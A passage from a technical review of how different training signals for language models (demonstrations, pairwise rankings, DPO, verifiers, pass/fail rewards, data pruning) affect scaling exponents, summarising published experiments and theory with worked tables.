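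In Utilitarianism, imitation meant learning to write the more pleasant scenario. A scenario's probability depends mostly on how ordinary its wording and events are, which is only loosely related to how pleasant it is. The same judgments could instead have trained a model to answer "the first" or "the second" when asked which scenario is more pleasant. By the equation above, most of the pairwise loss's advantage should then disappear.

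Classifying tasks as ranked or binary is partly a matter of judgment. HellaSwag has one labelled answer per question, but the team counts it as ranked because the other continuations are less sensible rather than strictly wrong. If the team fixed the classification before seeing the results, the probability that the three ranked tasks would show the three largest gaps by chance is 1 in 84. Moving HellaSwag to the binary group would leave only two ranked tasks and make HellaSwag a large exception among the binary ones.

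The results therefore support a narrower claim than the one about ranked and binary judgments, namely that the pairwise loss helps most when the rejected answer contains information that the preferred answer doesn't already imply. This claim fits the results on the three ranked tasks and the four ethics sets. It fits the code results only if heavy pretraining on Python had already taught the imitation models what incorrect functions look like.

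It remains unclear whether the slope differs between the two methods. The team plotted the gap as a difference in accuracy and reported no fitted exponents or errors for either method. The pairwise loss follows a power law with model size on some tasks but deviates from it on many, and on some the curve steepens at around 100 million parameters. An exponent fitted to this loss could not be compared with one for imitation, because the imitation loss measures something else. Refitting the accuracies as log-odds, with a ceiling fitted separately for each method, would be a better test.

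### Rankings as an intermediate stage

High-quality human comparisons are expensive, so Askell and colleagues also tried adding a training stage between ordinary pretraining and the final task. In this stage, which they call preference model pretraining, a model learns from millions of public judgments. They made 5.8 million pairs from votes on Stack Exchange answers, 1.1 million from votes on Reddit comments, and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that undid vandalism.

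With only 500 comparison pairs for the final task, the extra stage clearly helped models larger than about one billion parameters but did not help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it helped the large models less. When comparisons for the final task are scarce, the extra stage therefore makes accuracy rise faster with model size, and an experiment using only small models would not show the benefit.

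In this extra stage, binary data worked better than ranked data, the opposite of what the team had seen when training directly on a task. They converted each ranked pair into two binary examples. If answer A had beaten answer B, the model learned to score A higher with the label "good" than with "bad", and B higher with "bad" than with "good". Average accuracy on the final tasks was 5 percentage points higher after the binary version than after the ranked version with 500 pairs, and 2 points higher with 5,000.

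Their explanation is that a model trained on rankings learns a detailed order, much of which it has to unlearn if the final task orders things differently. Good/bad labels teach a less detailed order. They tested this with 676 made-up symbols in a random order. Models first learned a scrambled version of the order, made by swapping 10, 40, 160 or 640 pairs of symbols, and then the true one. The more scrambled the first order was, the more examples the models needed to learn the second, and with enough scrambling they did worse than models that had no first stage. Models that first learned only which symbols were in the top half did about as well as those that first learned the order with 40 swaps.

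This supports the explanation, although the real comparison was flawed because the binary version had twice as many pairs as the ranked version. Models made one pass through each, so they also trained for twice as long on the binary version. The finding doesn't contradict the earlier one, since "binary" here is a way of recording ranked votes and the underlying judgments are the same.

When the team used the pairwise loss alone in the extra stage, models eventually did worse than with no extra stage. Imitating the good answers alone made little difference. Adding the two losses together consistently worked better than using either alone. The team suspects that the pairwise loss alone lets a model rely on trivial features such as length, while predicting the text forces it to learn more about the language.

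*WorldPM* (2025) also trains models on forum votes, but on a larger scale, with about 15 million examples and models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models got steadily better at spotting deliberately deceptive answers as data and model size increased. On questions with a definite answer, only the larger models improved. On tests of subjective preference, there was no trend with scale. One would expect rankings to be most useful for subjective preference, so this result is a reason not to assume that every ranked signal has a steep curve. However, those tests reflect the tastes of a few people or AI judges, so a model that has learned what a large public prefers may have little room to improve on them.

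*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) uses a different intermediate task, telling apart the outputs of different policies. Validation loss on this task falls as a power law in both model size and training compute. A task based on comparisons can therefore have a regular scaling curve, but there is no imitation curve on the same measure to show which is steeper.

Larger reward models are not always better. *RM-R1* (2025) notes that InternLM2's reward model with 7 billion parameters beats its 20-billion version, and Skywork's 8-billion model beats its 27-billion one. These released models were not built as a controlled series, so something other than size may explain the results. *RM-R1* also reports that its own reward models, which write out their reasoning before they judge, gained more from training as their size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters.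 The scaling law it claims for them is based on a straight line fitted to three points.

### Newer models and equal budgets

Most recent comparisons use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without a separate reward model. DPO applies the pairwise loss to the model that writes the answers, and defines the score of an answer y to a request x as

r = β · log[p(y | x) / p_start(y | x)]

where p is the probability under the current model, p_start is the probability under the model before training, and β controls how strongly training holds the two together. An answer scores well if training has made it more likely. With DPO, researchers can train the same network on demonstrations or on rankings and compare what it writes. It may not get everything out of the rankings, though. When Huang and colleagues gave DPO and ordinary reward models the same comparisons in the same order, DPO's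 scores predicted human choices less accurately at all three sizes.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) compared demonstrations with rankings at equal budgets, which the original summarisation work had not done. They trained models on 100 to 20,000 total examples and varied the share of demonstrations from all to none, in more than a thousand runs. The four tasks were Reddit summaries, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school maths. Demonstrations alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples, but beyond that the share of ranked pairs in the best mixtures grew with the number of examples.

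On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 ranked pairs) did as well as 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs). The larger set had more of both, so the extra data appear to have added almost nothing. This looks more like imitation reaching a ceiling than a constant offset. Comparing sets by number of examples also understates the case for rankings where pairs are cheaper than demonstrations. In the maths task, where GPT-4o produced the annotations, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a ranked pair $0.0011.

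Model size mattered most when models were trained without demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on either demonstrations or ranked pairs. Demonstrations helped at every size. Ranked pairs alone did little or nothing for the smaller models, but with enough data they improved the larger ones on summaries and instruction following. Taken at face value, these results show a steeper curve for rankings than for demonstrations as models grow, and tests on small models alone would have understated the value of rankings.

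The cause seems to be that training on rankings alone has trouble getting started. In maths, the untrained model often gave an answer without any steps, and DPO penalises large departures from the starting model. Using demonstrations for a tenth of the data taught the model the expected format and raised maths scores by 15 to 20 percent. Small models may need this help more. If so, the curve is steep because they failed to get started, and it gives little evidence of how rankings scale once training works.

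On harder maths, the pattern over data is reversed. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) reports accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. With 100 examples, imitation reached 44 percent and DPO reached 67 to 71 percent. With 500 examples, they reached 61 and 74 percent, and with 7,500 they reached 72 and 78 percent. DPO's lead therefore shrank from at least 23 points to 6. Imitation also had the steeper curve in log-odds, gaining about 0.6 for each tenfold increase in data, while DPO gained between 0.2 and 0.3. Each problem has a definite answer, so this is closer to a test of binary labels than of graded preferences, but it shows that an advantage for pairs in small experiments needn't last.

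*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Imitation trained the models on the standard solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of answers the models had generated themselves. SimPO is a variant of DPO that scores an answer without reference to the starting model and averages the score over the answer's length.

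| Parameters | Before training | Imitation | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.6% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 26.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 31.2% | 54.4% | 49.1% | 38.7% |
| 3 billion | 10.7% | 18.4% | 14.4% | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 75.8% | 76.4% | 83.9% | 85.8% |

Imitation was level or ahead up to 3 billion parameters and behind at 7 billion, perhaps because a model that already solves three quarters of the problems has little left to learn from standard solutions. Curves that cross usually count as good evidence for different slopes, but this evidence is weaker because the test marked an answer as correct only if it was in the right format. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7 percent under this rule and 62.9 percent when the marking accepted other formats.

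The same applies to the crossing. With the more flexible marking, the 7-billion-parameter imitation model scores 3.9 points higher, at 80.3 percent, and the SimPO model scores 4.9 points lower, at 80.9 percent. SimPO's lead therefore falls from 9.4 points to 0.6. The apparent reversal in how well the methods teach maths was almost entirely a difference in how well they taught the answer format. On the harder MATH problems, which Li tested at 1.5 billion parameters, five training methods, including imitation and SimPO, scored within 0.54 points of one another.

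## Why a training signal could change the exponent

The experiments on rankings and demonstrations don't settle whether either has a steeper curve, but theory suggests how a training signal could change the slope. A new signal might change the function the model has to learn, let it learn at a faster statistical rate, train it on different situations, or give it more information per example. Several of these changes alter the exponent on one measure of scale but only the offset on another.

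### A different function to learn

A network trained to judge answers learns a different function from one trained to write them. The judge maps a request and a finished answer to a score, while the writer maps a request to a probability for each possible answer. In theoretical models of learning that are simple enough to solve mathematically, the exponent depends partly on the function being learned. If those models describe real networks, two signals that teach different functions can have different exponents even when they come from the same data.

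The simplest such model is linear regression on a long list of uncorrelated features, numbered from the one that varies most in the data to the one that varies least. Let λ_k be the variance of feature k. The list of variances is called the spectrum. The target, which is the function the model should learn, is a sum of the features with weights w_k. A model that misses feature k has an extra squared error of λ_k·w_k². Suppose that this quantity follows a power law, k^(−(1+a)). A model with N parameters can learn about N features, and if it learns the first N perfectly, its error is what the others contribute:

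L(N) = Σ_(k>N) k^(−(1+a)) ≈ N^(−a)/a

The exponent in model size is therefore a, which depends on both the spectrum and the target. For data with λ_k = k^(−2) and equal weights, a = 1, so a model 100 times larger has a hundredth of the error. If the target relies more on weak features, with w_k² = k^0.5, then a = 0.5, and the same increase in size only cuts the error to a tenth. Halving every weight would divide the error by four at every size, which changes the offset but not the exponent.

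The exponent for training time is different. Gradient descent learns strong features first, and after t steps it has learned roughly the features with λ_k above 1/t. With this spectrum, those are the first √t features, so the error falls as t^(−a/2).

Real networks also change their features as they learn. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) solved a model of this process in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*. Both example targets count as hard, meaning that they rely heavily on weak features. In their model, adapting the features to a hard target raises the exponent in training time from β to 2β/(1+β) but leaves the exponent in model size unchanged.

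| Exponent in | Equal weights | More weight on weak features |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Training steps, fixed features | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Training steps, adapting features | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Adapting features raises both exponents in training steps, but the target that relies more on weak features still has the lower one. The exponent in the number of training examples can also depend on the target. For a family of regression methods, *Scaling Laws are Redundancy Laws* (2025) derives an exponent of 2s/(2s + 1/b), where b measures how fast the spectrum decays and s measures how smooth the target is. With b = 2, raising s from 0.5 to 1 raises the exponent from 0.67 to 0.80. A power-law spectrum doesn't guarantee that the error follows a power law. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (2026) gives an example with an exact power-law spectrum in which the target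 hardly uses the weak features, and a main part of the error falls faster than any power of training time.

An experiment with image labels is the best evidence against this argument. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) grouped the 100 categories of CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, into fewer, broader ones. This changed performance but did not visibly change the exponent for training data. Adding noise to the images of a similar collection strongly changed the exponent. They suggest that networks mostly learn the structure of the images, whatever the labels. Their theory explains this by assuming that the inputs lie on a smooth surface with d dimensions. The distance from a new input to the nearest of D training examples then shrinks as D^(−1/d), so the exponent is proportional to 1/d for any smooth target. Learning to judge a set of texts might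 therefore have the same slope as learning to write them.

However, grouping categories is a small change, since a network that can tell maples from oaks has already learned most of what it needs to recognise trees. The linear version of Bahri and colleagues' theory also assumes that every feature has the same weight on average, which rules out the differences between targets that matter here. A judge reads the finished answer as part of its input, and changing the inputs did change the exponent, so their result is better evidence about relabelling the same inputs than about using a judge. For linear regression, *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation* (Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues, 2024) similarly proved that even the best choice of labels from another model lowers the error without changing the exponent in data.

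### A faster statistical rate

Statisticians distinguish a slow rate of learning, where excess error falls as 1/√n with n examples, from a fast rate, where it falls as 1/n. Excess error is the learner's error minus the error of the best predictor it could have chosen.

The slow rate comes from noise. To choose between two predictors whose error rates differ by g, a learner has to estimate both rates from n examples, and the estimates are off by around 1/√n, so the learner can't reliably tell the predictors apart until n is about 1/g². If the labels are clean and some predictor is always right, the learner can rule out any predictor that makes a single mistake. A predictor with an error rate of g makes no mistakes on n examples with probability (1 − g)^n, or about e^(−gn), so the predictors that remain have error rates of around 1/n. A signal that moved learning from the slow rate to the fast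 one would double the exponent from 1/2 to 1.

Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020), in *Strength from Weakness*, proved that cheap extra labels can do this. They call labels for the actual task strong, and noisy or less specific labels weak. A model first learns features from m weak labels, then a small predictor learns the task from those features and n strong labels. If the error on the weak task falls as 1/√m, the strong task reaches the fast rate, up to logarithmic factors, once m grows as n² for weak labels that are categories, or as n⁴ for weak labels that are continuous quantities. Ignoring constants, this gives:

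| Strong labels (n) | Error at slow rate | Error at fast rate | Weak labels needed (categories) | Weak labels needed (continuous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 million |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 million | 10^16 |

The proof assumes that one set of features predicts the weak labels and also nearly determines the strong ones. It also assumes that if small errors in the features do little harm on the weak task, they do little harm on the strong one. In experiments on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs in ten categories, the exponent in strong labels was 0.46 without weak labels. It rose to 0.97 when a simulated labeller with 90 percent accuracy supplied weak labels and their number grew as n². On CIFAR-100, with broad categories as the weak labels, it rose from 0.45 to 0.70.

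But the faster rate depends on which labels are counted. If the number of weak labels, m, is n², where n is the number of strong labels, then 1/n equals 1/√m. With 10,000 strong labels and 100 million weak ones, the error is 0.0001, the same as the slow rate would give for 100 million labels. Measured against all labels, the exponent is still 0.5. The result is useful when strong labels are expensive, such as those a doctor provides, and weak ones are almost free, but it doesn't show that the learner gets more out of each label. If m stays fixed while n grows, errors in the features set a lower limit on the total error, so the curve starts steep and then flattens.

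It is also unclear which of the usual training signals would benefit. A clean test of correctness seems more likely to allow fast learning than preferences that two labellers often disagree about. But noise doesn't always prevent the fast rate. Robinson and colleagues list estimating probabilities with the log loss, the loss used in imitation, among the problems that allow it. The exponents Hestness and colleagues measured for the amount of training data are all below 0.5, the exponent of the slow rate. These theorems describe a predictor of limited complexity, and large networks trained on text may be limited by something else.

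### Mistakes that compound over a task

A model that learns from demonstrations is trained only on situations that the expert got into. When it acts on its own, one mistake can lead to an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar situations, and that after its first mistake it gets every remaining step wrong. In a task of T steps, the first mistake is about equally likely to come at any step, so when one occurs, about half the steps are wrong on average. The expected number of mistakes is therefore about εT²/2. With ε = 0.001, the model makes an average of 0.055 mistakes in 10 steps and 4.9 in 100. A model that recovers at once makes only εT mistakes on average,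 which is 0.01 in 10 steps and 0.1 in 100.

DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced, trains a model to recover:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
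4. Add these answers to the data, retrain, and repeat.

If the resulting model has an error rate of ε in the situations its own actions lead to, its extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most extra cost a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When an expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to T. When mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for ordinary imitation.

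In these results, the exponent on task length drops from 2 to 1, but this does not by itself imply a different slope against model size. If ε = A·N^(−α), the total error is about A·N^(−α)·T²/2 for imitation and about A·N^(−α)·T for a model that recovers. At 100 steps, the first is about 50 times the second at every model size, so the curves are offset but have the same slope. With α = 0.3, an imitation model would need to be about 460,000 times larger to match the error of a model that recovers.

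The slopes against model size can still differ. A model can make at most T mistakes in a task of T steps, so while ε is well above 1/T, an imitation model makes close to T mistakes and its curve looks flat. The slopes can also differ if developers give longer tasks to larger models. If α = 0.3 and task length grows as N^0.1, the number of mistakes falls as N^(−0.1) with imitation and N^(−0.2) with recovery. ε may also fall at a different rate in situations the model creates than in those the expert creates.

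More recent theory disputes that imitation has to compound errors in this way. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed imitation with the log loss and counted mistakes by whole episodes instead of single steps. Suppose that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the learner chooses from a finite set of M policies that includes the expert's. A policy that departs from the expert in a fraction g of episodes survives n complete demonstrations with probability of about e^(−gn). The survivors therefore depart in a fraction of around log(M)/n, and the expected loss is at most of the order of

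R·log(M)/n

where R is the most reward an episode can offer. If the only reward is one point for success at the end, R = 1 and the length of the task drops out. If every step offers a point, R = T and the loss grows linearly, as it does with DAgger. Without further assumptions, asking the expert about the learner's own situations can't improve on this.

In experiments by Foster and colleagues with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse, and in the game they made it slightly better. Results for text generation were mostly similar but less clear. However, the dependence on the square of the task length returns if the model needs a separate rule for each step, and it can return if the expert acts partly at random, as people do when they write. The main result also doesn't cover models too small to represent the expert's behaviour, which make up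 the lower end of any curve over model size. Foster and colleagues still expect interaction to help in practice, and say that existing assumptions are often too coarse to show why.

The analogy with DAgger is incomplete for reinforcement learning. The model still trains on situations it has created, but it receives a reward instead of the right action, which DAgger's expert provides.

### Information per example

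Signals also differ in how much they can tell the model. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability p, the average information in a pass/fail result is its entropy:

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

Showing the model the correct answer instead provides −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the model assigned to that answer, so a less likely answer provides more bits. The essay *bits per sample*, on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, compares the two signals for a one-token answer.

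| Success rate | Pass/fail result | Correct answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 3.32 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 6.64 bits |

An untrained model choosing among 100,000 tokens would get about 0.0002 bits from a pass/fail result and about 17 bits from being shown the correct token. Like a pass/fail result, a comparison between two answers carries at most one bit, and less if the judge makes mistakes. If the judge is right 80 percent of the time whichever answer is better, the limit is 0.28 bits.

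The philosopher Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) applies this reasoning to current training methods. Predicting the next token of ordinary text gives a model at most 16 bits of information per token at the start of training and, Ord estimates, about 3 for most of it. In reinforcement learning on hard problems, a model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives a pass or fail result, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, the limit is a millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. His best guess is that models trained this way will improve at the tasks they train on but pick up fewer unplanned abilities.

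Ord also notes that these are upper limits, and models may not learn all the available information. Partial credit can raise the limit, and much of the information in internet text is worthless to users. *sft v rl* (2025) likewise argues that the limit comes from giving one binary reward per answer. Pass/fail results from K attempts at a problem carry at most log₂(K + 1) bits in total, or 3.2 bits for eight attempts. With rewards for intermediate steps, the information can grow with the length of the answer.

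*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that a few bits of information can be enough if they are the right ones. Reinforcement learning sometimes produces strong gains in as few as ten steps. Training a model to imitate its own successful answers supplies a signal on every token, but according to the essay it works less well, because most tokens have little to do with whether an answer succeeds and training on all of them buries the useful signal in noise. A reward measures success directly. But according to the essay, reinforcement learning works only when a strong model is already close to the desired behaviour, and rewards could not teach a model language from scratch.

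Two training signals can supply different numbers of useful bits per example and still have the same exponent. Suppose that error depends only on the total number of useful bits, and that a demonstration always supplies 1,000 times as many as a comparison. A model would then need 1,000 times as many comparisons as demonstrations to reach any level of performance, which shifts the curve without changing its slope. The slope changes if the ratio changes as the model improves, as it does with pass/fail rewards. When a model's success rate rises from 1 to 50 percent, each pass/fail result carries 12 times as much information, while a one-token demonstration carries less than a sixth as much as before. The curve for reinforcement learning could therefore start shallow and get steeper.

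A training signal with little information could also flatten the scaling curve for model size. The 2026 essay suggests that this is why larger networks helped less in older reinforcement learning, where agents learned games from scratch. If the signal has too little information to use a small network's full capacity, extra parameters have nothing to store. Starting from a pretrained language model would remove much of that limit.

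### Choosing which examples to learn from

Another way to get more information per example is to choose which examples to train on. Random examples become less useful as a dataset grows, because the model can already predict most of them. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) asked whether discarding redundant examples could make error fall faster with dataset size than the usual power law.

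"Beyond Neural Scaling Laws" first solves the problem of data pruning for a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. When the perceptron trains on n random examples, its error falls as 1/n. Keeping only a fixed fraction of the examples, those nearest the boundary, makes the error fall faster at first, but it then returns to the same exponent. Sustaining the faster fall requires keeping a smaller fraction as the original dataset grows. Each kept example then continues to supply about 1.4 bits of information, rather than less and less, and the error falls at least exponentially with the number kept.

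This requires ranking examples by difficulty almost perfectly. If the classifier that ranks them is off by an angle of 10 degrees, discarding more than 76 percent of a large dataset brings no further benefit, and the power law returns. At 20 degrees, the limit is 54 percent. With a small dataset, it is better to keep the easy examples instead.

Image classifiers trained on three standard collections beat the power law over part of the range. When Sorscher and colleagues used a barely trained network to rank photographs of house numbers, scaling went back to a power law, as the theory predicted. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the best ranking methods could discard only about 20 percent of the images without reducing accuracy.

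Later work is more sceptical. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example and keep the top ones generally fail when they keep 30 percent of the data or less. Since a better exponent depends on discarding an ever larger share of the data, the paper concludes that these methods cannot beat the power law. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives exact error curves for simple classifiers under different selection rules, and finds that pruning helps only under some conditions.

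Even when pruning works, the steeper slope is measured against the number of examples kept. Someone still has to collect the larger dataset, and most of the ranking methods need a label for every example in it. Sorscher and colleagues' own method ranks images without labels, so it could reduce the labelling needed, but it still requires collecting all the images.

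## Checking answers compared with copying solutions

An early sign that correct/incorrect labels might give a steeper curve than imitation came from grade-school maths. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 training problems and 1,000 test problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps of arithmetic and has a solution written by a person.

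The OpenAI team used these solutions in two ways, with GPT-3 models of 6 and 175 billion parameters. For imitation, a model made 20 passes through the written solutions and then gave one answer to each test problem. The other method, verification, had four steps:

1. Train a generator to imitate the written solutions, stopping after two passes so that its answers stay varied.
2. Let the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, and label each one correct if it ends in the right answer.
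3. Train a verifier on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.
4. Let the generator write 100 solutions to each test problem, and submit the one with the highest score.

With the full training set, verification at 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed imitation at 175 billion, a gain the team equates to a 30-fold increase in model size. Verification didn't help when there were few training problems, and overtook imitation only as the training set grew. The 175-billion-parameter verifier needed fewer problems to overtake imitation than the smaller one. The team thinks a verifier with little data memorises the right answers before it learns to recognise correct reasoning.

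The curves therefore cross, but verification had 100 attempts at each test problem and imitation had only one. Later results on GSM8K show how much that difference can matter. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate the written solutions. Its error rate was 41.1 percent with one answer per problem, 22.3 percent when it submitted the most common of 96 answers, and 14.8 percent when a verifier's scores weighted the votes. Voting alone, which needs no verifier, accounts for about 70 percent of the improvement. An imitation model that voted over 100 answers would have been a fairer baseline for Cobbe and colleagues. Its curve might also have been steeper, though they fitted no exponents to either method.

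Askell and colleagues found almost no advantage for pass/fail labels on Python functions. They had both methods rank the same 100 programs, so sampling could not favour the labels. This and their stronger imitation baseline may each help explain why their result differed.

As in the code experiment, having more solutions to choose from did not always help. The accuracy of Cobbe and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter verifier rose up to 400 solutions per problem, then fell.

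### Expert solutions and scored attempts

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical argument that scoring a model's attempts can produce a steeper curve than copying solutions. It starts from a pretrained base model that may write up to H tokens per answer. In verifier-free training, the learner copies n correct solutions, or traces, from an expert and sees no scores. In verifier-based training, the base model writes n attempts and an annotator scores them, so the learner never sees an expert's solution.

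The score rewards both correctness and speed. Each token scores 0 until the text reaches the correct solution and 1 from then on. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, an attempt that reaches the solution at token 300 scores about 700.

The team compares each trained model with the best expert whose behaviour stays within a set distance of the base model's. The shortfall is the difference in average reward. In the worst case, the shortfall of any verifier-free method is at least of order

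H/√n

while a simple verifier-based method has a shortfall of at most order

H/n

With a fixed token budget, error falls at the slow statistical rate, n^(-1/2), when a model learns from expert traces, and at the fast rate, n^(-1), when it learns from scored attempts, where n is the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, matching 1,000 scored attempts would take a million expert traces.

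Copying is slow because the expert solves the same problem in different ways, and this variation is noise to the learner. Scores don't have this noise, since the same attempt always gets the same score. The learner can therefore rule out any candidate verifier that doesn't match the scores. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case score across the remaining verifiers.

If n grows in proportion to H, the shortfall for copying grows as H/√H = √H while the shortfall for scoring stays constant, so the gap between them also grows as √H. The table sets n equal to H and ignores constants.

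| Token budget and number of examples | Shortfall, copying | Shortfall, scoring | Copying shortfall as a share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

Measured in tokens, the gap grows tenfold with every hundredfold increase in H. The maximum reward is H, so the gap shrinks tenfold as a share of that maximum. Copying therefore falls further behind in total reward but not in reward per token.

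### When the advantage should appear

The result depends on two properties of the base model. Heterogeneity means that its attempts at the same problem earn widely varying rewards. The bound for copying is of order σ/√n, where σ measures this spread, and it becomes H/√n only when σ grows in proportion to H. Anti-concentration means that a fixed share of the attempts beat the average reward by at least √κ standard deviations, where κ limits how far the expert may differ from the base model. This ensures that there are good attempts that scoring can identify.

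Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a problem with a budget of 1,000 tokens, and κ is 0.5, the value Setlur and colleagues used to check real models. An attempt then has to beat the average by 0.71 standard deviations.

| Ten attempts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Reward to beat | Attempts that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reach the solution at token 200, five at token 800 | 500 | 300 | 712 | 5 |
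| Nine reach it at token 400, one never does | 540 | 180 | 667 | 0 |
| All ten reach it at token 500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The model with fast and slow solutions meets both conditions. Correct traces of both kinds look equally worth copying, but the fast ones score higher, and the model already produces them half the time. When nine of ten attempts are equally fast and one fails, the rewards vary but no attempt stands out above the rest. When all ten take equally long, there is no variation to make imitation harder, and the lower bound on the imitator's shortfall disappears.

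For Llama models on the MATH competition problems, about a quarter of correct attempts beat the average by the required margin. If a model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, about 2.5 percent of all its attempts are correct and meet that margin. The bound for scoring is inversely proportional to this share, so it is much weaker for models that rarely succeed.

### The experiments

Setlur and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial task where GPT-2 XL had to produce a hidden five-token sequence that depended on the input. One copy of the model learned by imitating correct answers, and another by reinforcement learning with a trained verifier. With a budget of 64 tokens, reinforcement learning improved much faster than imitation as training data increased, as the theory predicted. With 1,024 training prompts, reinforcement learning stayed close to the expert up to much larger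 token budgets than imitation did, then slipped as the verifier became less accurate. Imitation outperformed reinforcement learning when the team made the base model's attempts less varied.

The experiments on MATH used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For imitation, the team joined a random number of wrong solutions to a correct one, to teach the model to keep trying until it succeeded. The verifier-based method picked the best of N separate answers. With 16,384 training examples, it used tokens about eight times as efficiently as imitation. With a budget of 4,096 tokens, it used training data about six times as efficiently.

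Each of those factors comes from a single setting, so a constant offset could also produce it. To test the slope, the team increased the token budget and the training data together. The gap in accuracy grew faster than linearly with log H, which the team takes as support for √H. But any positive power of H also grows faster than log H, as does the square of log H. These possibilities are hard to tell apart because the budgets covered only a 16-fold range, from 512 to 8,192 tokens.

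The imitation data also favoured the hypothesis, because adding a random number of wrong solutions makes traces vary in length, and copying should do badly when trace lengths vary. The verifier-based models on MATH used best-of-N selection because reinforcement learning took too much compute at large token budgets. Best-of-N selection only approximates the first few rounds of reinforcement learning.

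The largest model in the study, s1, has 32 billion parameters and learned by imitating reasoning traces from Google's Gemini Thinking model. At equal token budgets, using a verifier to choose among many short answers worked better than making s1 reason for longer, both on MATH and on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. This comparison varied the computation used to answer but kept the training data fixed. The three model sizes appeared in different experiments, so they provide little evidence about the slope in model size.

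### Limits of the theory

The lower bound for copying describes the worst case. Every verifier-free method does that badly for some combination of expert and reward, but a real collection of solutions may be much easier to copy. Setlur and colleagues saw this on MATH, where imitation beat best-of-N on the problems with the least varied attempts. These problems were a minority, so best-of-N still did better overall.

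The theory also limits how good the expert can be. An expert that chose only from the best fraction f of the base model's attempts would need κ = 1/f − 1. With κ = 0.5, it could discard only the worst third. An expert that always produced a solution the base model writes once in 1,000 attempts would need κ = 999. At most about one attempt in 1,000 could then beat the average by the required margin, which would make the bound for scoring at least 1,000 times weaker.

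This matters for distilled reasoning traces, which often come from a much stronger model. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of training have produced good results with large token budgets. Suppose a teacher solves 90 percent of problems and a student that copies it solves 75 percent, 15 points short. A model that learned from its own attempts might come within a point of the best policy near its starting point, but if that policy solves only 60 percent, the model still ends up well behind the student. Scoring can therefore have a better exponent relative to its own target and still produce a worse model.

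The reward also depends on speed, because a model earns the number of tokens left in its budget when it solves a problem. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a model that solves every problem at token 900 earns an average of 100. A model that solves a fifth of the problems at token 100, and never solves the rest, earns an average of 180. The second model scores higher, though most users would prefer the first. The team replies that the best expert can keep improving with a larger budget only by solving new problems, so a model that stays close to it must solve them too. That argument applies to large budgets, and it doesn't give an exponent for accuracy.

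The scores also contain more information than a correct/incorrect label, because they show when an attempt first reached the solution. A budget of 1,000 tokens allows 1,001 possible scores, or up to 10 bits per attempt instead of one. On MATH, the verifier learned from correct/incorrect labels, so its success there doesn't depend on the extra detail.

### Labels for each step

A labeller can judge every step of a solution (process supervision) or only its final answer (outcome supervision). Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two on GSM8K. Annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The outcome verifier learned from 96 attempts at each of about 7,100 problems, labelled automatically. The team measured the error rate on final answers and how often a solution with the right answer contained a wrong step.

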